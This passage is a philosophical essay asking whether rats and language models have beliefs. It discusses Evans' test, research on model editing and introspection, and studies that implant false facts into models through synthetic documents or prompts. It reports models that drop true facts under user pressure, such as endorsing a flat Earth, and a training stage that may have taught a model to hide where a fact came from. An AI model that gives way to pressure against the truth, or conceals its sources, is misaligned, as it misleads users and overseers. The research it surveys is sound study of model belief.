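*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports the clearest case of rats using the same information in opposite ways. The experimenters put a salt solution three times as salty as seawater into the mouths of 12 rats through a tube. Just before each dose, a metal lever slid out of the wall. A lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing. The rats did not have to press any of them. After at least 50 pairings of the first lever with salt,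 the rats turned away from it whenever it appeared, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

One night the researchers gave the rats injections that made their bodies react as if they lacked salt, a state they had never been in before. The next day the salt lever came out, but without any salt. The rats immediately went to it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. They had not tasted the salt since the injections, so they could not have learned that they would now like it. When their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever partly repelled them again.

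Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula. If we leave out rewards expected later, it amounts to

> *V* = *r* + log *κ*

where *V* is how attractive the lever is now, *r* is the value the rat has learned for it, and *κ* depends on the state of the rat's body. In the normal state *κ* is 1, so log *κ* is 0 and the lever keeps its learned value. Suppose that value is −2. If a lack of salt raises log *κ* to 5, the lever's value becomes 3, though the rat has learned nothing new.

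But *κ* cannot simply make everything more attractive, because the rats showed no more interest than before in the sugar lever or the third lever. They must have stored the information that the salt lever goes with a *salty* taste, not just a nasty one. That information led them to retreat from the lever when they had enough salt and to approach it when they lacked salt, so its effect depended on what they needed.

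Approaching and chewing the lever is still a strange way to get salt, because the solution had always arrived regardless of what the rats did. Robinson and Berridge point out that in earlier experiments, rats that lacked salt for the first time did not work harder at actions that had produced it until they had tasted it again. The exceptions included rats pressing a lever that was itself a distinctive signal for salt. The effect of a signal does not always change so readily. In *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, rats that tended to approach a lever signalling food kept doing so after the food had been paired with illness, while other rats approached less.

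### Heyes and Dickinson's criteria

In "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed criteria that would exclude behaviour like chewing the lever. They held that we should explain an animal's action by its intentional states only if experiments show that the action results from a desire for some outcome and a belief that the action produces it, and that the two interact rationally. An experimenter can test for the belief by changing whether the action produces the outcome, and for the desire by changing how much the animal wants the outcome.

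The philosopher Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, explains how two kinds of behaviour in rats do on these tests.

| Behaviour | If it no longer produces food | If illness makes the food unappealing |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching the place where food arrives | Continues | Declines at once |
| Pressing a lever for food | Declines | Declines after the rat tastes the food again |

Heyes and Dickinson therefore counted lever pressing, but not approach, as intentional action. Someone who saw only how quickly each behaviour responded to illness might have guessed the opposite.

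The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff criticised the criteria in 1995. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) report and answer their objections in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*. One objection was that no experiment can test a belief in isolation, because we can always explain a failure by changing some other assumption about the animal. Heyes and Dickinson agreed, and gave the example of an experimenter who makes a hungry rat thirsty, sees no change in how it works for sucrose solution, and wrongly concludes that its action is not intentional. Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had found that rats do adjust to thirst, but only if they have previously consumed the solution and food pellets while thirsty.

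Allen and Bekoff also questioned whether an animal that keeps approaching food, even when this prevents the food from arriving, must lack the belief that approaching works. Some chicks in an experiment of this kind still got food about 30 per cent of the time, which might be enough to maintain that belief. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson described a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food. Pecking the signal then began to cancel the food, and the pigeon eventually stopped pecking. Once it stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It completed this cycle twice in 40 trials. The food that revived the pecking came only when the pigeon did not peck, so that food can hardly have maintained a belief that pecking works.

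This is a good reply about the pigeon, but Allen and Bekoff complained more generally that the criteria take too little account of how animals evolved and live. Bekoff and Allen (1997), in *Cognitive Ethology*, similarly object to Heyes' earlier advice to study animal minds in the laboratory rather than the field. Their complaint counts somewhat against any attempt to settle Evans' question with these experiments. A rat alone in a box with a lever and a food tray has no young to protect and no rival to poison, so its behaviour can't show that rats never use their information in such ways.

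### Whether a few needs are enough

Heyes and Dickinson's criteria are weaker than Evans' test, since an animal could meet them with one belief and one desire. But a rat can use its information about a lever to serve more than one need. If pressing the lever produces sucrose solution, the rat can use this information when hungry and, with the right experience, when thirsty. It can also stop pressing after the solution has made it ill.

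Two or three needs do not seem enough to pass Evans' test, because a simple definition of the kind Wright discussed still works. We can describe the salt rats as retreating from the lever when they have enough salt and approaching it when they need more. To describe lever pressing, we would need a few more clauses about hunger, thirst and what the rat has recently tasted. No such list would cover everything a person might do with the information that a food is poisonous.

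It would be unfair, though, to require a rat to have as many projects as a person, because an animal with few desires would then fail however well it used its information. A better question is whether the rat could use the information to satisfy a *new* desire without special preparation. The salt rats had never lacked salt before, but their behaviour may not show this, because wild animals often lack salt and rats may have inherited a connection between that need and that taste. A thirsty rat has to try the solution before it will adjust its pressing, but it does not have to relearn what the lever does. The information about the lever is therefore available for the new need once the rat has found out what the solution is worth to it when thirsty.

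Hurley's account allows for this partial flexibility. She argues that animals can have "islands of practical rationality", where they combine ends and means flexibly without being able to use the same information everywhere. For example, a monkey that knows that A dominates B and B dominates C might work out that A dominates C, but be unable to use the same sort of reasoning to work out that one tree has more fruit than another. Hurley offers this only as a possibility, but it shows how an animal could have reasons for action without the unrestricted inference that Stich and Evans associated with belief.

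Rats do combine some things they have learned separately. In *Generation and characterization of a tamoxifen-inducible, Cre driver rat for transgene expression*, researchers presented cue A with cue B, then taught the rats that B meant a reward. When the researchers later presented A without a reward, the rats responded to it more than to a comparable cue that had no link to reward. The rats had apparently connected A with B and B with the reward. But this result could come from a chain of associations, and it is far from showing that a rat can combine its information with almost anything else it has learned.

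So Evans' example oversimplifies real rats. If belief comes in degrees, a rat's information about what a lever produces is some way up the scale, above its information that a food once made it sick. This does not refute the principle that a belief must be able to serve many projects. Even if rats passed the test easily, that would show only that they have beliefs, and Evans could have chosen a simpler animal for his example.

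If thirst can change what a real rat does with its information about a lever, that also doesn't help someone who thinks that speakers believe the axioms of a theory of meaning. Wright already thought the case for belief in the axioms was weaker than the case for belief in rats, and this makes the comparison even less favourable to the axioms.

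## Linguistic rules in computers and neural networks

Machines offer evidence that rats do not, because people can read and change what a machine stores. This makes machines useful for studying what a stored rule of language would need to count as a belief. Some computer scientists have set a very low standard for belief.

### McCarthy's thermostat

The American computer scientist John McCarthy argued in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that even a thermostat has beliefs. His thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the dial setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy ascribed three possible beliefs to it: that the room is too cold, too hot or OK. He also ascribed one goal to it, that the room should be OK. In his view it has no other beliefs, not even about whether the heating is on.

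We can compare a person who believes that the room is too cold with a thermostat in the state McCarthy calls believing this.

1. The person may turn up the heating, put on a jumper or, if they want their guests to go home, do nothing. The thermostat can only send a signal to the furnace.
2. If the person learns that the heating has been on all day, they may conclude that the boiler is broken. The thermostat has no other beliefs for its state to combine with, and McCarthy agreed that it does no reasoning.
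3. The person can also think that the soup is too cold or that the room is too small. The thermostat cannot recombine anything in this way. McCarthy himself said that the structure of "The room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's.

The state therefore fails Evans' test on action, on inference and on concepts.

A thermostat with a dial still follows one short rule about the difference between the reading and the setting. McCarthy mentioned a slightly richer description, on which the thermostat has one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. The effect of the information then depends on the goal, since a reading of 18 degrees turns the heating on if the dial is at 21 and off if it is at 15. But the same rule covers every case, and it is shorter than the description needed even for the rats that lacked salt.

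McCarthy's best defence of ascribing beliefs to thermostats was practical. When it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. The cause was a stuck valve. Thinking about beliefs can help to locate a fault, but he could equally have asked which sensor was giving a wrong reading. The explanation requires only that the thermostat carries information about the temperature, as the states that register binocular disparity carry information about depth.

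McCarthy would probably not have minded this criticism of his thermostat example. He called the example partly a provocation, and said he would not try to meet objections that begin "Unless it also does X". Evans' test is an objection of that kind, so the disagreement is partly about how to use the word "belief", like the one between Harman and Stich. Still, McCarthy's own criteria favour much richer systems. He wanted a machine's beliefs to include their obvious consequences, and he preferred to ascribe beliefs that explain more of what the machine does as a rational pursuit of its goals. The thermostat meets these criteria about as poorly as anything with beliefs could, and McCarthy admitted that ascribing beliefs to it has only modest benefit.

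### A parser with written rules

A thermostat contains no sentences, so perhaps it fails only because it has nothing that looks like a belief. A parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, can contain plenty. Suppose that a programmer gives one a file with these rules:

- A sentence can consist of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase.
- A noun phrase can consist of "the" followed by a noun.
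- A verb phrase can consist of a verb followed by a noun phrase.
- A singular subject takes a singular verb.

The parser divides "The dog chases the cat" into "the dog" and "chases the cat", then divides each part further. It reports an error for "The dog chase the cat", because the verb does not agree with its singular subject. Quine's puzzle about equivalent grammars does not arise for this parser, because anyone can open the file and see which grammar it uses.

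Some AI researchers have treated stored sentences as beliefs. Hadley (1989), in *The Many Uses of 'Belief' in AI*, calls this the syntactic theory. On this theory, an agent believes exactly the sentences in a special region of its memory, its "belief base". Hadley noticed that the definition seems circular, because we need to know what makes that region a *belief* base. He suggested that it is one because the agent is willing to act as though the sentences there are true, or at least to use them as premises when planning, unless it wants to hide its beliefs.

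By this standard, the parser does not believe its rules, because it makes no plans. Suppose the same computer also runs a planning program for a language school, whose belief base includes "If singular subjects take singular verbs, the old textbook is right." The planner will not conclude that the old textbook is right, because it never reads the parser's file. If a programmer copies the rule into the planner's belief base, the planner can draw that conclusion and use the rule to decide which books to order, which answers to mark wrong and which mistakes to put in an exercise.

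The copy comes much closer to passing Evans' test than the original, even though both are the same string of symbols. So storing a rule explicitly is not enough to make it a belief. The example also weakens Richard's suggestion that stored grammar fails to combine with beliefs only because it is in a different format. The parser's rules and the planner's beliefs can have the same format and still never combine, because no process uses both.

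The parser cannot put its rules into words as a person with explicit knowledge can, although writers on AI often call such rules "explicit knowledge". A programmer could add a command that prints the file containing the rules, but the same command would print any other text file, so it would not show that the parser could use the rules for anything new.

### Davies' three constraints

Nobody writes rules of grammar into a language model, which is a network of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Its developers train it to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, and training adjusts the connections to improve the predictions. A chatbot writes its answers by repeatedly predicting the next word, usually after some further training. According to Budding, there is fairly robust evidence that these models represent rules of grammar. But individual connections generally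 do not correspond to individual rules, so we cannot read the rules off the network as we can with a parser.

Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as Davies' causal-structure account defines it. She focuses mainly on facts and meaning rather than grammar, and her example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies set out three constraints for such systems in 1990.

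| Constraint | What it requires | How the small network could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic description | The inputs and outputs represent something | The inputs are about attractions and the outputs name cities |
| Causal systematicity | Transitions that share a pattern of meaning have a common cause inside the system | One mechanism leads from every sentence about the Eiffel Tower to "Paris" |
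| Syntactic structure | Inputs of the same kind share a property that engages the common cause | The same pattern of activity occurs whenever the input is about the Eiffel Tower |

"Syntactic" here refers to whatever physical property of an input determines its effects, not to grammar. The most important constraint is causal systematicity. A network that memorised every sentence separately could give all the same answers, but it would fail this constraint for the same reason as the reader who pronounced 125 letter strings from a list.

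Davies denied that networks meet the constraints if they represent each word as a pattern of activity over many units. His argument, as Budding presents it, goes roughly as follows:

1. A system tacitly knows a rule only if the transitions that fit the rule have a common cause.
2. They have a common cause only if the inputs share a property that engages it.
3. In these networks, a word's pattern of activity changes with its context. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee", for example, differs from the one in "a cup of coffee".
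4. So the inputs that involve coffee share no such property. (From 3.)
5. So the network does not tacitly know any rule about coffee. (From 1, 2 and 4.)

Budding replies that premise 2 is too strict if it requires an identical property in every input. Language models have an embedding layer, which turns each word into a long list of numbers. We can think of each list as a point in a space with many dimensions, where words with similar meanings are close together. Budding thinks this closeness is enough for the model to process such inputs similarly.

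This reply seems right as far as it goes. Ruth understands the name "a" whether someone whispers it or writes it down, though the sound and the ink have almost nothing in common. Some earlier process must identify both as the same name, but that is no reason to deny that she has a single state for it. The step from premise 3 to line 4 is also doubtful, because patterns that differ in detail can all lie in one region of the space, and a mechanism could respond to any pattern in that region. In most current models, the embedding layer gives "coffee" the same list of numbers in both phrases, and context changes those numbers only in later layers.

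Davies' conclusion would also put these networks in the same class as a look-up list, even though networks often handle new inputs very well and a list is useless for an input not on it.

But being close together does not guarantee a common cause. A network could process neighbouring inputs through separate mechanisms, just as a dictionary has separate entries for "coffee" and "coffin" despite their closeness. Budding therefore also needs evidence about what happens inside actual models.

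### Ann, Bill and Claire

An older objection is that neural networks are the wrong sort of system to have anything like rules. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that some human abilities come with related ones. For example, anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Ann to Claire". Building sentences out of symbols would explain this, because the same symbols can fill either position. A neural network might be able to represent one sentence but not the other. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that the problem remains.

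Paul Smolensky proposed a type of network that avoids it. He represented each word and each role as a list of numbers, and combined a word with its role by an operation called the tensor product, which multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. In this way, a network could represent the first sentence as

> Ann ⊗ introducer + Bill ⊗ person introduced + Claire ⊗ person they meet

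and the second by swapping Ann and Bill. The parts are the same in both. But Smolensky accepted that a network needs considerable ingenuity to achieve what systems of symbols do almost for free.

This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to explain human thought by saying only that the brain is a neural network, but it is less of a challenge to Budding. Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know what *guarantees* that the two abilities come together, whereas Davies' constraints concern how a particular system works, whatever made it work that way. Nothing about brains in general guarantees that Ruth will have 20 states for her language while Tom has 100. Similarly, a language model's general design may not determine whether training will give it common causes or many separate ones.

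### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding's evidence about actual models comes from 2022 experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early language model. To find where the model stores a fact, they disrupted its internal activity until it no longer completed a sentence correctly. They then restored the activity bit by bit until the right answer came back. Certain modules in the middle layers seemed to matter most.

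Next they altered the connections in one of these modules so that the model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The model then usually gave the new answer for other wordings too, and most of its answers about unrelated things stayed the same. If it had memorised each wording separately, changing one should not have changed the others. This is better evidence than a pattern of loss, which can mislead us. It does so with Davies' speaker C, whose list of meanings depends on a supply of nutrients.

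The evidence still has weaknesses, several of which Budding acknowledges. Some edits did not spread to other wordings, and some changed unrelated answers, perhaps because the same units take part in many processes. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits in the places Meng's method identified. Budding suggests that a fact may be spread over several layers, which Davies could accept. But an edit might also override the original fact at a later stage instead of changing it where the model stores it, in which case a successful edit would be weak evidence about what produced the original answer.

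The gap is larger for linguistic rules. The edit changed one fact about the Eiffel Tower in the model, across different wordings. Even Tom, who stores 100 sentence meanings separately, could have a common cause behind his responses to different wordings of the same sentence. To find something like an axiom for a name, researchers would have to change what the model connects with the *name* and show that its answers change correctly for every predicate, as Ruth's would if she discovered that "a" refers to Henry.

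Budding's conclusion, which is about causes inside the model, is compatible with Evans' argument. She mentions his point that beliefs have a wider range of uses than tacit knowledge, and leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge.

### Asking a model about grammar

We can ask of a language model, as of a speaker, whether the information that shapes its sentences also shapes its answers to questions about sentences. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) studied this in 21 models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*.

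They used 1,048 pairs of sentences in which a small difference makes one sentence ungrammatical, as in "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". For each pair, they measured the model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is how much more likely the model is to produce one sentence, *S*₁, than the other, *S*₂:

> Direct preference = log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂)

For the other measure, they asked the model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2". They asked each question of this kind twice, with *S*₁ first in prompt *p*₁ and second in prompt *p*₂:

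> Stated preference = ½ [(log P("1" | *p*₁) − log P("2" | *p*₁)) + (log P("2" | *p*₂) − log P("1" | *p*₂))]

Averaging the two orders removes a bias towards one answer. If a model favours "1" by the same amount regardless of the sentences, the results from the two orders cancel and the stated preference is zero.

All the models did better than chance on both measures, but the measures often disagreed about which pairs were difficult. Song and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 means two methods agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree. Raw agreement would be misleading here because, if each method judged 90 per cent of the pairs correctly, they would agree on 82 per cent of the pairs even if their mistakes were unrelated (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). With a kappa of 0.25, they would agree on only slightly more, 86.5 per cent.

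The researchers then tested for introspection, in which a model's answers draw on its own internal information in a way that no other model's could. Because similar models' answers would also match each other's probabilities well, a comparison with very different models could not establish introspection. Song and colleagues therefore included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. If a model could introspect, its answers should predict its own probabilities better than those of such a near-twin. They found no such advantage on the 294 pairs where the models differed enough to be informative. The correlation between stated and direct preferences never rose above 0.25, even within one model. They also found no evidence of introspection in a simpler experiment on which of two words better continues a text.

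Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better on the direct measure than when they answered questions, while larger models did the opposite. It would be surprising for the larger models' answers to be more accurate if they relied only on a degraded copy of the information behind the models' sentences, so the answers probably draw partly on something else. However, the direct measure doesn't reflect grammar alone, because the probability of a sentence also depends on how common its words are.

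These results resemble the isolation of a speaker's rules, but the isolation seems to go further in the models. An English speaker who cannot state the principle that rules out "John's mother likes himself" can still tell that the sentence is wrong, and linguists generally assume that this judgement comes from the stored rules. In the models, even judgements about sentences seem partly disconnected from whatever shapes the sentences they produce. This negative result cannot show that no model has the connection, and Song and colleagues allow that larger models might. All the models they tested date from 2024, and developers have released much more capable ones since.

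*Looking Inward* (2024), by Felix Binder and colleagues, is more favourable to introspection. They trained models to predict their own responses to imagined prompts, such as what the second character of an answer would be. The models did this better than other models that had learned the same facts about them. Song and colleagues object that the advantage might come from differences between the models, and that it appeared only after special training. The models also failed when their responses were long, and had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or follow-up question would sway them.

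Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict its response by simulating it internally, which would explain why models have trouble predicting long responses. If so, the ability to make these predictions would not show that a model had access to any rules. People can do something similar when they silently try out a sentence to check whether it sounds right, and this teaches them nothing about c-command.

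### Rules learned from textbooks

A chatbot that is asked what is wrong with "The dogs barks" will probably say that a plural subject takes a plural verb. The language model behind it could have learned to *state* this rule from the grammar books, language courses and linguistics papers in its training text, and to *follow* it from millions of ordinary sentences. It would then resemble the linguist in Stich's example, who both stores a rule and believes it. So the chatbot's answer does not by itself show that it has better access to its grammar than most speakers have to theirs.

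Some textbook rules misdescribe how people speak, which makes it easier to tell whether a rule stated by a model comes from textbooks or from the grammar the model uses. For example, generations of pupils were taught never to end a sentence with a preposition, but they still asked "Who are you going with?" A model trained on the same books can state this rule and break it in the next line, so the stated rule is very unlikely to be a report of the grammar it uses.

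One could test the textbook explanation by training a model on text that doesn't discuss grammar, or by teaching a model an invented rule only through examples, and then checking whether it can state the rules it follows. The closest result that Song and colleagues discuss is by Jan Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write insecure code and found that the models could then describe their code as insecure. The models could not have learned this about their own code from a textbook. Song and colleagues suggest, however, that earlier training may already have linked insecure code with descriptions of it as insecure. Describing code as insecure is also much easier than stating a rule of grammar.

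A model can also make grammatical mistakes on request. Asked for a story narrated by someone still learning English, it may write "The dogs barks." Its information about agreement then seems to help it write both correct and incorrect sentences, just as the practical joker's knowledge of what "red" means can serve opposite ends. But the model might be using the rule it learned from textbooks, or imitating learners' mistakes in its training text. Neither would involve the state that normally makes its verbs agree.

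Researchers could test whether the state behind a model's verb agreement also lies behind its explanations of agreement by altering that state, as Meng and colleagues altered a model's stored location for the Eiffel Tower. If the model began to write "The dogs barks" in ordinary prose but still explained correctly why that is wrong, that would be good evidence of two states with the same content. Evans would need to say the same about a speaker who has ordinary beliefs about names. If the explanations changed along with the prose, and not because the model was reading its own mistakes, a single state would probably lie behind both, and it would be less isolated than Evans took a speaker's axioms to be.

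## Whether a language model's factual states serve many projects

A rule of verb agreement has little use outside speaking and understanding language, but a fact can matter to almost anything a person does. Someone who believes that cakes bake at 350°F may use this to bake a cake, write a recipe, program an oven or ruin someone else's cake. If language models have beliefs, we are therefore more likely to find them in what models store about facts than about grammar. To pass Evans' test, a single state would have to contribute to many uses of a fact, and its effect on each use would have to depend on what else the model believes and wants.

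### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether an observer who knows how strongly a model seems to believe something can predict what it will decide. Each of their cases involved an unknown with two possible answers, in one of three domains:

- Medicine: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, given details such as age, weight and medical history.
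- A game: whether a certain player in Werewolf is a werewolf, given the transcript so far. Most players of Werewolf try to identify the hidden werewolves before the werewolves eliminate them.
- Science: whether the first of two conditions in a social science experiment produced a higher average result than the second, given a description of what the participants saw.

They asked nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases per domain. Three questions were about how likely the event was, and the other 13 called for a decision. One of those 13 called for a simple decision, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 specified the stakes.

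Suppose that missing a real case of kidney disease is *r* times as bad as screening a healthy patient. If *p* is the probability that the patient is ill, the expected cost is *rp* without screening and 1 − *p* with it. Screening is therefore better when

> *p* > 1 / (*r* + 1)

The same threshold applies to a bet that gains *r* points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise. Some prompts described how bad the mistakes would be, some offered the bet, and some just stated the threshold. The table shows what someone who puts the chance of disease at 15 per cent should do if they care only about the expected result.

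| *r* | Threshold | Expected gain from the bet | Screen the patient, or accept the bet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | −0.55 points | No |
| 4 | 20% | −0.25 points | No |
| 9 | 10% | 0.50 points | Yes |
| 19 | 5% | 2.00 points | Yes |

Smolin and Wilder did not treat any one answer as the model's belief. They inferred a degree of belief *z*, between 0 and 1, for each case, and assumed that it affects each decision *j* in a simple way:

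> logit Pr(yes to decision *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* logit(*z*)

Here logit(*x*) means log(*x* / (1 − *x*)), and β*ⱼ* is positive, so a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. For a given model and domain, α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* stay the same, and only *z* varies from case to case. The researchers fitted the formula to some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also predicted the answers about likelihood from the decisions.

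The predictions were good for the most capable models. Concordance, which measures how often the predictions put two cases in the right order, was between 0.8 and 0.95, where guessing would score 0.5. The predictions accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. They were much worse for weak models, because those models' decisions were only loosely related to *z*. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted the other answers over 90 per cent as well as the full set of answers did.

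A harder version used one formula for all the ways of describing the stakes:

> logit Pr(yes) = α + β [logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

where τ is the threshold that the stakes imply. The researchers could then leave out a description of the stakes, a domain, or both when fitting the formula. Even if they had never used a strong model's bets, or any of its decisions about kidney disease, they could still predict its bets about kidney disease well. Predictions for weaker models deteriorated much more. Weaker models also reacted to the wording, and often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

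These results count against the idea that a strong model answers different forms of question from separate, inconsistent habits, but they do not show that a single state produces all the answers. Sixteen separate mechanisms would also give answers that rise and fall together if each took sensible account of the patient's age and medical history, just as Tom's list of 100 sentence meanings agrees with what Ruth derives from her axioms. The models also reasoned afresh before each answer. To show that one state produces all the answers, researchers would have to change that state and see whether the answers changed together.

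### Facts implanted by training

Researchers have tried to make such changes by giving models false beliefs. Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it would even advise someone who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that the new information was fragile. When prompted with "Rome has a tower called", the model did not name the Eiffel Tower.

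Later work compared editing with other methods. Slocum, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, a paper unrelated to Thompson's of the same name, tried three ways of implanting 24 false facts in a model called Llama 3.3 70B:

- Prompting: instructions at the start of the conversation presented the false fact as persuasively as possible.
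- Editing: a more recent relative of the Eiffel Tower method altered selected connections in the network.
- Document training: the model received further training on 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts, all written by an AI as if the fact were true, along with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

The researchers measured the depth of a belief by how widely the model used it, how well it survived challenges, and how closely the model's internal activity resembled its activity for true statements. One of the false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F. To see how widely the model used it, they asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for commercial bakeries, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. The estimate depends on the fact only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. These tasks match two parts of Evans' test fairly well, since the code puts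 the information to practical use and the estimate requires the model to combine it with other information.

| Method | Use in other tasks | When challenged | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Frequent | Often gave up the false fact | Resembled activity for true statements, but a stricter test could tell them apart |
| Editing | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Document training | Frequent, except for the most absurd facts | Usually kept the false fact | Even the stricter test could not distinguish many of the most plausible facts from true ones |

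In one challenge, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second AI argued with it over four turns. Models trained on documents often argued back. Giving a different model more time to reason also made little difference. That model noted that baking at 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

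Document training failed mainly on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This resembles the fragmentation of human belief, in which people use information for one task but not another.

Many separate pieces of information, rather than a single state, could also explain the successes. The documents described a whole world in which the fact was true, including some of its implications, so training might have implanted many pieces of information that agree. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a main reason the model used the facts so widely, which fits this explanation. But the tasks looked very different from the documents, and the false law of gravity even affected estimates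 of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. One way to test this would be to correct the trained model only about recipes and check whether its oven code and its estimate of maintenance costs change too.

### A false fact in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger largely avoid this problem in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (November 2026). They trained a single small model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. The training documents covered many false facts, and each document was preceded by the false fact it was about. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen in training.

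One of the test facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas. The researchers asked the model to plan a visit to Canada's capital with the altitude in mind, and to say which national capital in North America is the highest. On simple questions about new facts like this, the original model accepted the fact without citing the prompt as its source only 9 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts, then by about 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of facts, reaching 86 per cent at 10,000.

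Here one sentence has many effects, and no training document described a Himalayan New York. Replacing the sentence should change both the travel plan and the ranking of capitals. This is much better evidence of a common cause than agreement among answers.

But people can also draw many conclusions from something they merely suppose. A novelist who imagines New York in the Himalayas can work out that visitors would need time to get used to the altitude, without believing that the city is there. So wide use in reasoning is not enough to distinguish belief from supposition. One difference is that a person who merely supposes something will normally say they are only supposing it if asked whether it is true.

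The results on that point were mixed. The model gave up the false fact more easily under pressure than a model trained on documents about that fact alone. The researchers also used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a model's internal activity is pushing it towards. In the original model, words such as "false" and "wrong" came up much more often when the prompt contained a false fact. In the trained model, they came up at similar rates for false and true facts. This suggests that the model was not rejecting the fact internally, though a novelist absorbed in a story does not keep thinking "false" either, and does not believe the story. Sutradhar and Roger accept that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes a fact or is only going along with it. They also warn that a further stage of training, which penalised any mention of the prompt, may have taught the model to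 keep quiet about where the fact came from without increasing its belief in it.

### Beliefs under pressure

Evans' test does not require a belief to be firmly held. Someone may stop believing that a friend lives in Germany as soon as another friend corrects them, but until then the belief can serve any number of projects. Other beliefs are harder to give up because so much depends on them. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (May 2026), Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla looked for beliefs of this kind in language models.

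They chose five propositions: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that the Moon landings happened, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. A user denied each one and pressed the model for 20 turns without offering specific evidence. Some turns appealed to friendship and trust. Others argued that a model cannot really know anything, because its convictions are only statistics from its training data.

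All eight models from October 2025 eventually endorsed the false claim or suspended judgement, typically after three to eight turns. Their eight successors, tested in February 2026, were better at resisting appeals to friendship, but they also gave way eventually, mostly to arguments about whether they could know anything.

The scoring was strict, since the researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in any of the five runs. A model with a 10 per cent chance of giving way at a turn in each run would have a 41 per cent chance of being counted as failing there (1 − 0.9⁵). The researchers did not test people, who might also play along with a persistent user.

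A model can give up a claim easily and still use its replacement flexibly. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, it wrote that ships fade into the haze rather than sink below the horizon. It had combined the new claim with information about ships to reach a further conclusion. It is hard to tell from the words alone whether it had changed its mind or started telling a story.

### Whether good prediction is enough

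Interpretationists think we do not need to find a single state. They hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its behaviour well enough by treating it as a rational agent that has them. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's classic statement of this view, that any system predictable in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer".

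Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied interpretationism to ChatGPT in 2025. According to Lederman and Mahowald's *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), interpretationism says that a system has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour more simply than the alternatives and accurately predicts what it would do in many situations, including ones that never arise. The simplicity requirement rules out McCarthy's thermostat and Evans' rat, since a short rule describes their behaviour just as well. Interpretationism doesn't require each belief to correspond to a particular internal state.

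Smolin and Wilder's results indicate that the strongest models come close to meeting the interpretationist standard, at least for the kinds of decision tested. Evans seems to ask for more, because his wording suggests a single state that serves all the projects. Suppose that one mechanism in a model writes recipes, another writes oven code and a third estimates costs, and that each separately stores a baking temperature of 350°F. An interpretationist could say the model believes that cakes bake at 350°F. Evans could reply that no single state in the model serves all three projects, as a belief would.

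However, the two views disagree only if the three mechanisms always stay consistent with each other, even when the model learns something new. If the model learned a new temperature for recipes but went on writing oven code for the old one, the interpretationist's predictions would fail too. For the mechanisms to always stay consistent, something in the model would have to keep them so, and it would serve much of the same function as a single state.

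### Goals given in a prompt

Both views also require desires. In Smolin and Wilder's study, the prompts supplied the goals.

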